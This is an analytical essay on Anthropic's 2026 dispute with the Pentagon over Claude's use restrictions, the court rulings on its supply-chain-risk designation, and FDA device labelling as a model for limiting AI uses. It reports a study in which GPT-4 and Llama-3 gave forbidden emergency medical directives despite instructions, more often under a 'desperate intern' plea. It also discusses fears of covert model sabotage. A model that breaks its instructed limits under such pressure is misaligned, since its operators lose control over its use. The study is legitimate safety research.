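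Hegseth's remark about other vendors was also a poor answer on the merits. A competitor's silence does not make its model reliable and has no bearing on whether surveillance is wrong. But the remark was a strong bargaining point. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to comply (Fortune, 2026).

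### Whether the Department treated the two differently

Most of the evidence suggests that the Department did not distinguish between the two restrictions. It made the same demand about both, with the same deadline and the same threatened penalties. According to Lawfare, the government said in court that it feared Anthropic would build undisclosed guardrails into its products to carry out "the company's private view of morality", a description that excludes technical reasons.

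Michael also evidently counted an Anthropic executive's question against the company without needing to know what kind of doubt was behind it. The executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and in his memorandum Michael treated the question as a sign of hostility. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, doubted that the work was right or had some other concern. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

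Some evidence suggests that the two kinds fared differently near the end of the negotiations. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported on a memo in which Amodei told employees that the Department had proposed removing a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". If that was the last point in dispute, the two sides may have come closer to agreement on weapons than on surveillance. This could be because reliability-based restrictions are easier to negotiate or, more simply, because the Department had more immediate use for Claude in analysing data than in controlling autonomous weapons. The report is second-hand and gives only Amodei's side.

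### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Earlier that day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that OpenAI and most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI (2026) claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

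The contract gives the Department the wording that Anthropic had refused to sign. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI kept technical control. It runs the models only in the cloud, operates the safety measures itself, and can update the classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests) to check that nobody crosses its red lines. It does not put models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as drones) because someone might use them there for autonomous lethal weapons.

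Anthropic had been in the reverse position. Its contract named the forbidden uses, but it had no way to detect a breach. OpenAI's arrangement probably protects better against autonomous weapons than against surveillance. A weapon that must act without a connection to a data centre cannot use a model that runs only there, but a data centre is well suited to analysing millions of records. For surveillance, OpenAI's technical protection depends on whether its classifiers can tell a forbidden search from a permitted one. Axios reported doubts that OpenAI's wording would have satisfied Anthropic.

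Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in April. It allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, quotes a clause that describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" as unintended and improper uses. These are the two uses over which Anthropic had fought. But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

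The phrase about human oversight could apply to autonomous weapons alone or to surveillance as well. Oversight makes sense for weapons, because a human who approves each attack can catch the machine's mistakes, and a weapon under that kind of control is no longer fully autonomous. But it leaves most of the objection to surveillance unaddressed. An official who supervises the profiling of millions of citizens may make it more accurate, but the government is still watching them. If the phrase does cover surveillance, Google accepted a condition suited to a reliability-based restriction for a use that Anthropic had opposed on principle.

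Google also has less control over its safety measures than OpenAI does. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures, while Google agreed to adjust its settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that his employer "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Fortune (2026) reported in May that Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. By then xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms.

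Google did turn down other military work. Tom's Hardware reported that the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. A company that stays out of a project doesn't need a contract clause, monitoring or the customer's agreement. Declining the work protects the company's principles, but it doesn't stop a competitor from building the swarm.

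The Department could therefore accept a contract that named autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as improper uses. It insisted that Google leave it the final decision, but it let OpenAI control its own filters, which can in practice block a lawful request even though the contract permits all lawful purposes. This makes it harder to believe that Hegseth objected only to vendors having a veto. He may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared mainly about winning the public argument over who was in charge.

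### How far the case generalises

The Department praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but declined to work on them. The reliability-based restriction became part of a dispute about authority even though it was described as technical. Customers therefore don't always respond to such restrictions with test results or research funding.

The negotiation is much weaker evidence about whether reliability-based restrictions generally fare better than values-based ones. Anthropic defended both at once, so nobody knows what the Department would have done if the company had dropped the surveillance restriction and kept only the one on weapons. By the end, each restriction was also based to some degree on both reliability and values, and Anthropic never proposed a trial that would have shown whether the Department was willing to meet a technical condition.

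The arguments may have mattered less than other factors. Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex", and his memorandum complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press. He also held stock in xAI, a competitor, according to reporting that The Next Web cites. The Pentagon also has power that few other customers have. A hospital that dislikes a developer's terms can buy from someone else, but it cannot threaten to have the developer excluded from federal contracts.

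The most useful missing evidence is the draft that Michael attached to his email of 4 March. If the draft kept a firm restriction on weapons but weakened the one on surveillance, the reliability argument may have had some effect after all. If it weakened both in the same way, Anthropic's reasons probably made little difference to the terms it could get.

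## Does it matter in court why a developer restricts a use?

In ordinary commercial law, a developer's reason for restricting a use seldom matters. A seller may generally choose its customers and its terms. The US Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for sellers trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A developer has the same right to put a restriction in a contract whether it doubts its model's reliability or objects to the use morally.

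Both sides in Anthropic's lawsuits agreed that the government could choose its AI vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the Department of War was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Lawfare likewise wrote that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. Anthropic sued because the government had gone further and declared the company a security risk.

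### Conditions and promises in a licence

The reason may matter more after a customer breaks a restriction. The developer's remedies then depend on whether the restriction is a condition of the licence or only a promise. A copyright licence permits someone to copy, adapt or distribute a work, which otherwise only the copyright owner may do. A customer who breaks a condition loses that permission, so any further copying infringes copyright, while one who breaks a promise keeps the permission but is liable for breach of contract.

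For a breach of contract, a court usually awards the money the owner lost. For copyright infringement, the owner can more readily seek an injunction (an order to stop). An owner who registered the copyright in time can also claim damages set by statute, without proving a loss.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied files from a programmer's free software for controlling model trains. The licence allowed copying "provided that" users met certain terms, such as marking their changes, but the company ignored these terms. A lower court treated this as, at most, a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that the terms were conditions of the licence, so the programmer could sue for copyright infringement even though he charged nothing for the software.

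The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, set a limit in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the early levels of the game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, which owned the game, forbade such programs in its terms of use. The court held that a player who breaks a licence term infringes copyright only by doing something the law reserves to the owner, such as unauthorised copying. Playing with a bot was not such an act, so the ban was only a promise. The judges feared that software owners could otherwise turn any conduct they disliked into infringement. (Blizzard won part of the case under a separate law against bypassing technical protections.)

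Most AI use restrictions resemble Blizzard's ban. A police force that uses a model to profile people doesn't copy any more of it than a school that uses it to mark essays. Meta's licence for Llama is a harder case because users download a copy. But a ban on military use concerns what they do with that copy, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's numerical parameters. A developer will therefore usually have to sue for breach of contract, whether the restriction the customer broke was based on reliability or on values.

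The developer's reason could then affect the remedy. A developer that restricted a use because of its model's defects might prove a financial loss, such as the cost of claims from people the model harmed. A developer that objected on moral grounds may have no financial loss to prove. That makes damages a poor remedy but strengthens the case for an injunction, which courts grant when money is inadequate. Injunctions are generally unavailable against the US government, however, because federal law generally limits contract and copyright claims against it to money. If the Department had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could probably have sought compensation but not an order to stop.

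### Two supply chain laws

The Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from the defence authorisation act for 2011. Lawfare traces it to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Just Security, a legal publication, called it a tailored authority for protecting the military's most sensitive systems.

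The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also covers sabotage and malicious functions, but the risk may come from "any person", and the listed acts include the broader verb "manipulate". Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review exclusions under this law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

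### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, including its claim that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions.

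Lin rejected the government's argument that the dispute involved only a contract negotiation and no speech. She held that Anthropic was engaging in protected speech when it told the Department, in private and in public, about its red lines and "the practical and moral reasons" for them. She ranked neither kind of reason above the other. She based the protection on the subject of the speech, the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, which she considered a matter of great public concern. A company that had spoken only about error rates could presumably have claimed the same protection.

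The government did not dispute that its actions would deter speech. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures remained in force.

Lin relied largely on what officials had written to judge the government's motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". These words made the motive easier to prove, and an official is less likely to use them about a purely technical objection, so the moral side of Anthropic's case may have helped it.

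The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin found that the government had not proved this, since the Department had worked under the restrictions for two years and shown no sign of distrust. The government also said in a filing that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded from this that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties simply by accepting the Department's terms.

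The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts apply when the state acts as an employer or a customer. Lin refused to apply it because the penalties went far beyond ending a contract. The government admitted that Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had no basis in statute. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too.

This protection covers Anthropic's explanations but not the restrictions themselves. The ruling does not require the Department to accept a contract that forbids surveillance, and Lin expressly left it free to end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means.

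### Sabotage and the black box

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". On this reading, a developer's reason for a restriction does not matter if the developer states the restriction openly. A hidden refusal might count as sabotage even if the developer added it to prevent accidents.

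The government's main evidence was Michael's memorandum of 2 March. He warned that the Department would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with declarations that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government offered no contrary evidence and then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes that would be hard to detect.

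Lin also found this unpersuasive. The Department decides when to deploy each version. It runs its own tests, using prompts that resemble its real tasks, and had produced no evidence that these tests were inadequate. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only concern specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which Lin traced to the company's questions and public criticism.

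The black-box argument is a risk for developers that defend a restriction on grounds of reliability. Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons partly on the ground that Claude could behave in ways its makers did not intend. A government can cite the same uncertainty against the supplier, arguing that nobody can be sure what a new version will do. The argument failed in California because it applied equally to Anthropic's competitors.

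Lin also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it lacked a genuine and reasoned basis. Michael had written his memorandum one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. The law requires the Department to explain why less intrusive measures would fail, and it had not done so. The Department's own rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the assessment.

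### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which included Judge Neomi Rao. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition of supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

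The act at issue was manipulating a product to deny some of its functions, and the majority accepted that a supplier could do this without a bad motive. Anthropic repeated that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Under this reasoning, a developer gains no obvious advantage by restricting a use for technical reasons. A model trained to refuse a task denies the customer a function, whether the reason is that the model performs the task badly or that its developer thinks the task is wrong. The court's focus on new versions is especially awkward for reliability-based restrictions, because a developer normally makes a model fit for a task by training a better version, and the majority saw each new version as another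 chance for Anthropic to change what Claude would do.

The majority also considered the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified it as the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, but that explanation could do little to help it under the majority's test, which concerned what the company could do to the product.

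Anthropic's free speech claim failed on causation. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for its "refusal to assent to a contract term", not for supporting more regulation of AI. The majority therefore attributed the exclusion only to the restriction, and not to the arguments for it.

### Henderson's dissent

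Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have required subversive intent. At the hearing in May, she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she reasoned that because "manipulate" appears in the law beside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it should cover only similarly subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

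Henderson would have made motive relevant only to separate honest suppliers from deceptive ones. An honest supplier would be safe whether it doubted its product or objected to the use. She also warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but may not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable objection to a supplier that wants to keep both the contract and the restriction. It justifies the designation less well, because the Department could have ended the contract without calling Anthropic a security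 risk.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different designations under different definitions.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Broadest verb for the act | Subvert | Manipulate |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| What the court required | A covert, hostile act | Manipulation, whatever the motive |
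| Result | Set aside | Upheld |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but that definition did not control its reading of the 2018 law. The outcomes are also compatible in practice, since Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit left Claude excluded from the Department's supply chain.

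The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered Michael's memorandum, but Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute. They may have differed partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, which contained the most hostile language. On fair procedure, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, but the D.C. Circuit held that the need for speed allowed the Department to do so afterwards. Hegseth rejected Anthropic's response on 3 June.

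In April, before it reached the merits, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and was reluctant to manage how the Department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

Anthropic gained constitutional protection in one court because it had given moral reasons in public. In the other court, under the broader law, good motives did not help, and nothing in the majority's reasoning suggests that a purely technical reason would have helped more. Together, these results mean that a developer with government customers can lose its place in the military supply chain over a restriction, even if the government may not punish it for explaining why the restriction exists.

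### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with precedent.

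Several outsiders agreed that the ruling reaches too far. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported a rehearing, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. Catholic theologians also supported a rehearing because they considered Anthropic's position consistent with Church teaching.

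The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, openness will protect a developer under both supply chain laws, but if it adopts the majority's, a developer's reasons will still be irrelevant under the 2018 law.

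### Could the government compel a developer to supply its model?

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Lin treated the threat as evidence that the security concern was not genuine, because Hegseth had proposed to call the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger. Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so no court has ruled on whether it could remove a use restriction or what defence a developer would have.

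Under the Act, arguing that a system is unfit for a use seems to be a better defence than objecting to the use on moral grounds. The government must connect its order to national defence, and a developer can argue that a weapon liable to hit the wrong target does not help defend the country. A moral objection does not dispute the government's need. The Act has no general exemption for conscience, and the federal statute that protects religious exercise would be of little help to a company whose objection is secular.

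Commerce Department regulations under the Act may also help. They let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer unwilling to meet its regular terms of sale, provided it does not discriminate among customers. Anthropic could say that it has never supplied a model for fully autonomous weapons, and cite its admission that it never tested Claude for that purpose. A developer could make the argument about regular terms for both reliability-based and values-based restrictions, since the argument depends on how consistently the developer applies its terms. Anthropic had already relaxed its policy for national security customers, so a court might doubt that the two remaining restrictions were regular terms.

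The unfitness defence has serious weaknesses, however. The Department already had Claude and wanted a contract clause removed, not a new product. It could say that it knew the risks, would test Claude itself and accepted responsibility for the results. The Act also protects companies from liability for damage caused by obeying an order, which weakens any argument based on the cost of accidents. Courts usually defer to the military's judgement of what it needs, and a developer's doubts about its own product may not outweigh that. The defence would barely apply to surveillance, because Anthropic's main fear was that Claude would be effective at it.

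An objection based on conscience might have more force under the Constitution, depending on what the government ordered. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create expressive work that conflicted with her beliefs. If the government ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to help with tasks it now refuses, Anthropic could argue that the model's trained values are the company's expression and that the order would force it to express different ones. The argument would be much weaker against an order that only deleted a restriction on a use from a contract, since Anthropic would not have to create anything and could still criticise that use publicly.

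## How does medical device labelling turn technical unfitness into a legal limit?

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit for the uses Anthropic had restricted, and Anthropic and the Department of War had no agreed procedure for finding out. Medical device law provides such a procedure. In the United States, unless the risk is low, a company must usually satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is suitable for a medical purpose before marketing it for that purpose. This restriction applies both to devices that would fail and to devices that nobody has checked.

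### From intended use to label

The process starts with a product's intended use, the purpose for which its manufacturer markets it. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. The same technology can therefore be a medical device for one use and not for another. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of software that analyses images of the retina, which is a device if it is intended to find disease but not if it is intended to identify people entering a secure building.

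The FDA sorts devices into three classes by their intended use and risk to patients. Most class I devices, such as bandages, reach the market without FDA review. Class II devices must meet additional requirements written for their type of device, called "special controls". Makers of class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need clinical trials to get FDA approval.

Most class II devices that need review go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Equivalence requires the same intended use. A novel device has no such predecessor, but if its risk is low to moderate, the maker can use De Novo review instead, as Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains.

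The authorisation covers only the device's stated use, which appears on the label. The labelling rules are in Part 801 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Labeling*). They require a prescription device to come with its indications, which are the conditions and patients it is for, and any relevant warnings and contraindications. A contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the device because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit.

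A missing indication means only that the maker has not obtained authorisation for a use, perhaps because it never studied that use, whereas a contraindication means that the use has been found dangerous. Both limit what the maker may promote, although doctors may generally depart from the label.

### Evidence beyond the label

A manufacturer cannot avoid review by writing a narrow label and advertising a broader purpose. Section 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*) defines intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, spoken statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its sale. But it cannot conclude that the maker of an authorised device intends a new use solely because the maker knows that health professionals use the device that way.

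In *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter to a maker of fitness wristbands, the FDA rejected the company's claim that a feature giving daily estimates of the wearer's blood pressure was a wellness tool. The FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It cited the website's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights" and a colour-coded gauge that showed a target range. It also wrote that Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh the product's design, and that some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

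Selling the feature without authorisation was itself the violation, so the FDA did not need to show that the estimates were wrong. It described how a falsely low reading could cause harm, such as by delaying treatment until someone had a stroke, and left Whoop to prove that the feature worked. Whoop said it had validated the estimates against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, but it had not submitted that evidence for authorisation. The FDA warned of seizure, an injunction or fines.

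The dispute ended without a ruling on accuracy. In June 2026, the FDA told Whoop that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for a modified version of the feature. It cited Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling, and new FDA guidance on wellness products. A limit of this kind can therefore end because the regulator changes what the limit covers, as well as because the maker proves its product fit.

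### One device from trial to label

IDx-DR is AI software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through De Novo review. A family doctor's practice can use it because no specialist has to review its results.

The FDA's public summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software's indication to detecting "more than mild" retinopathy, with one model of camera, in adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The label is for patients without visual symptoms. It warns users not to use the software to screen for diabetes or rely on it to find glaucoma or any other disease. Children are outside the indication, and the application included no clinical data to support use on them.

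The trial closely matched the indication. IDx, the manufacturer, enrolled 900 people aged 22 or older at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's results.

IDx could fully analyse the results of 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. Both results exceeded the thresholds IDx had to beat, which were set in advance at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, though sensitivity did so narrowly. Another 35 participants had no completed expert grading. If all of them had more than mild retinopathy, sensitivity would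 have been 80.7%, below the threshold.

The FDA accepted retinopathy-screening software that missed about one in eight of the people it was supposed to find. It reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch a missed case, and that a false alarm would only send a patient to the eye specialist they should see every year anyway. Fitness depended on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how often it happened. Killing the wrong person cannot be corrected later, so a reasonable error rate for weapons would have to be much lower. The FDA's decision shows that a regulator can set an acceptable error rate without demanding perfection.

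IDx would have to return to the FDA with more evidence to widen the indication. The special controls for this type of device require clinical data that support the indications, collected under the expected conditions of use, and data on how results vary with the user and the camera. Adding children would probably mean testing the software on children. Adding glaucoma would mean a trial against expert diagnoses of the disease, and possibly another De Novo application if no equivalent device were on the market. The process is easier for later devices of the same type. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* notes that their makers can seek 510(k) clearance by comparing them with IDx-DR.

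### Updating a model after authorisation

The evidence the FDA accepted for later versions of IDx-DR depended on what had changed. In 2021, the agency cleared a new user interface without new clinical data, according to Innolitics. A usability study had confirmed that untrained operators could still take good enough pictures.

A new version of the algorithm, cleared in 2022, required a new submission, but the company did not have to recruit a new group of patients. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a retrospective study of 850 participants from the original trial. Sensitivity rose from 87.37% with the old version to 87.69% with the new one, and specificity also rose slightly. The share of participants who received a usable result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%.

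A predetermined change control plan can spare a manufacturer some of these submissions. The FDA (2024) divided the plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Under the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

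For example, a maker might plan to retrain its software on more retinal images and release the new version only if its sensitivity on a fixed test did not fall. The maker could not use the plan to turn a retinopathy test into a glaucoma test, because the changes should generally stay within the device's intended use. IDx's 2018 application already contained a simpler protocol that specified how large a change would require a new 510(k) submission.

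A similar plan might have reduced the D.C. Circuit's worry about new versions of Claude. Anthropic and the Department could have agreed on which behaviours a new version must preserve and which tests it must pass before deployment. The Department already tested new versions, so the plan would have added a written agreement to an existing practice. It would not have settled who decides what Claude may be used for.

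### How a usage policy differs

In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's usage policy by quoting a declaration that the policy covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Those terms would suit a medical device label. "Not developed", like a device's intended use, concerns the maker's purpose, and "not ready" concerns fitness. Neither phrase covers Amodei's moral objection to mass domestic surveillance.

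IDx-DR's label and Anthropic's policy both exclude certain uses, but only the label is part of a system for deciding when an exclusion should end. An outside regulator reviewed a defined study against a threshold set in advance, and the manufacturer knows how to apply for approval of more uses. Anthropic writes its own policy and has no comparable study or threshold for autonomous weapons. Its restriction on those weapons is more like a missing indication than a contraindication, because it rests on doubts about the model in general rather than a study of that use.

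A device label lists the uses the maker may promote, and any other use is outside the authorisation, whereas a usage policy lists forbidden uses and generally permits the rest. The manufacturer of IDx-DR, for example, may not market it for a new medical use until it has evidence for that use. Someone who thinks of a new use for Claude may normally try it unless a rule already forbids it.

Device makers usually want to sell their products for more uses, and the FDA stops them until they have evidence. In the Pentagon dispute, the customer wanted more uses and the maker, Anthropic, restricted them. A regulator's finding that Claude was fit for autonomous weapons would have removed Anthropic's reliability objection, but an FDA-style authorisation would have permitted Anthropic to sell Claude for that use without requiring it to.

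### When a product has no single intended use

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for one disease, so a single trial could test everything it is meant to do. Claude is a general-purpose model, and nobody could run a trial for every question a user might ask it. Success at one task would not show that it was fit for another.

Developers of general-purpose models commonly tell users not to rely on the models for clinical decisions, but *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that people increasingly use them for health decisions anyway. The Whoop letter suggests that a disclaimer gives limited protection once the developer designs or advertises a product for health. The rule about a maker's knowledge may not protect the developer much either, because it covers authorised or exempt devices used by health professionals, not an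 unauthorised chatbot that patients consult on their own.

The FDA treats some software for health professionals more leniently. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
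- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first condition, so it remains a device.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its enforcement around the third condition. Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the condition. But the FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concluded that more products could reach the market without FDA review. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the FDA had made such changes without seeking public comment. They quoted the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

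The FDA kept stricter rules for cases where a professional cannot properly check the software's output. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may qualify for the lenient treatment, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does not, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning in an emergency. Software that advises patients or their carers also counts as a device, though the FDA does not enforce the requirements for every such product.

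Anthropic's rule on medical advice similarly relies on a qualified reviewer to make up for doubts about the model. The FDA also asks whether the reviewer has the time and information to disagree, which is a better test of whether the review will catch mistakes.

### Keeping a chatbot within its limits

A chatbot might not stay within a narrow intended use, even if its developer specified one. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), using 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it should support a professional's judgement and never give a specific directive, especially in an emergency.

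The researchers wrote scenarios for five medical specialties and ran each one five times per model. When they asked about preventive care, every final answer stayed within the limits, though Llama-3 sometimes began to give a forbidden answer and then replaced it with a refusal. In emergencies such as cardiac arrest and opioid overdose, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates.

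The researchers also tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. GPT-4 then gave device-like advice in 80% of responses with the basic instructions and 68% with the added examples. For Llama-3, the figures were 36% and 76%.

All the advice was clinically appropriate, so better medical knowledge would not have stopped the models from breaking the limit. Weissman and his colleagues compared such answers to "off label" use, or use outside a product's authorised purpose. They suggested that the FDA might authorise general decision support, or assess the developer instead of each product, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the best way to establish safety across so many uses.

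The percentages are a poor guide to current models because both models tested are now old, and each gave only 25 emergency responses per set of instructions. The researchers also applied the FDA's 2022 guidance, which was stricter about single recommendations than the 2026 guidance. But the 2026 guidance still treats software for emergencies as a device, so the change does not undermine their main result.

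Good answers from a model may also fail to help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some of them using one of three chatbots. Although language models had scored almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, the people who used the chatbots identified relevant conditions in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. They did no better than people who used other resources, such as an internet search. IDx had guarded against this problem by testing its software with untrained operators in the clinics where they would use it.

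A company can avoid part of the difficulty by building a product with one medical purpose on top of a general model. *Blocking the Reflection* reports that in January 2026 only one language-model system for decisions about individual patients, Prof. Valmed, was classified as a medical device in the European Union.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

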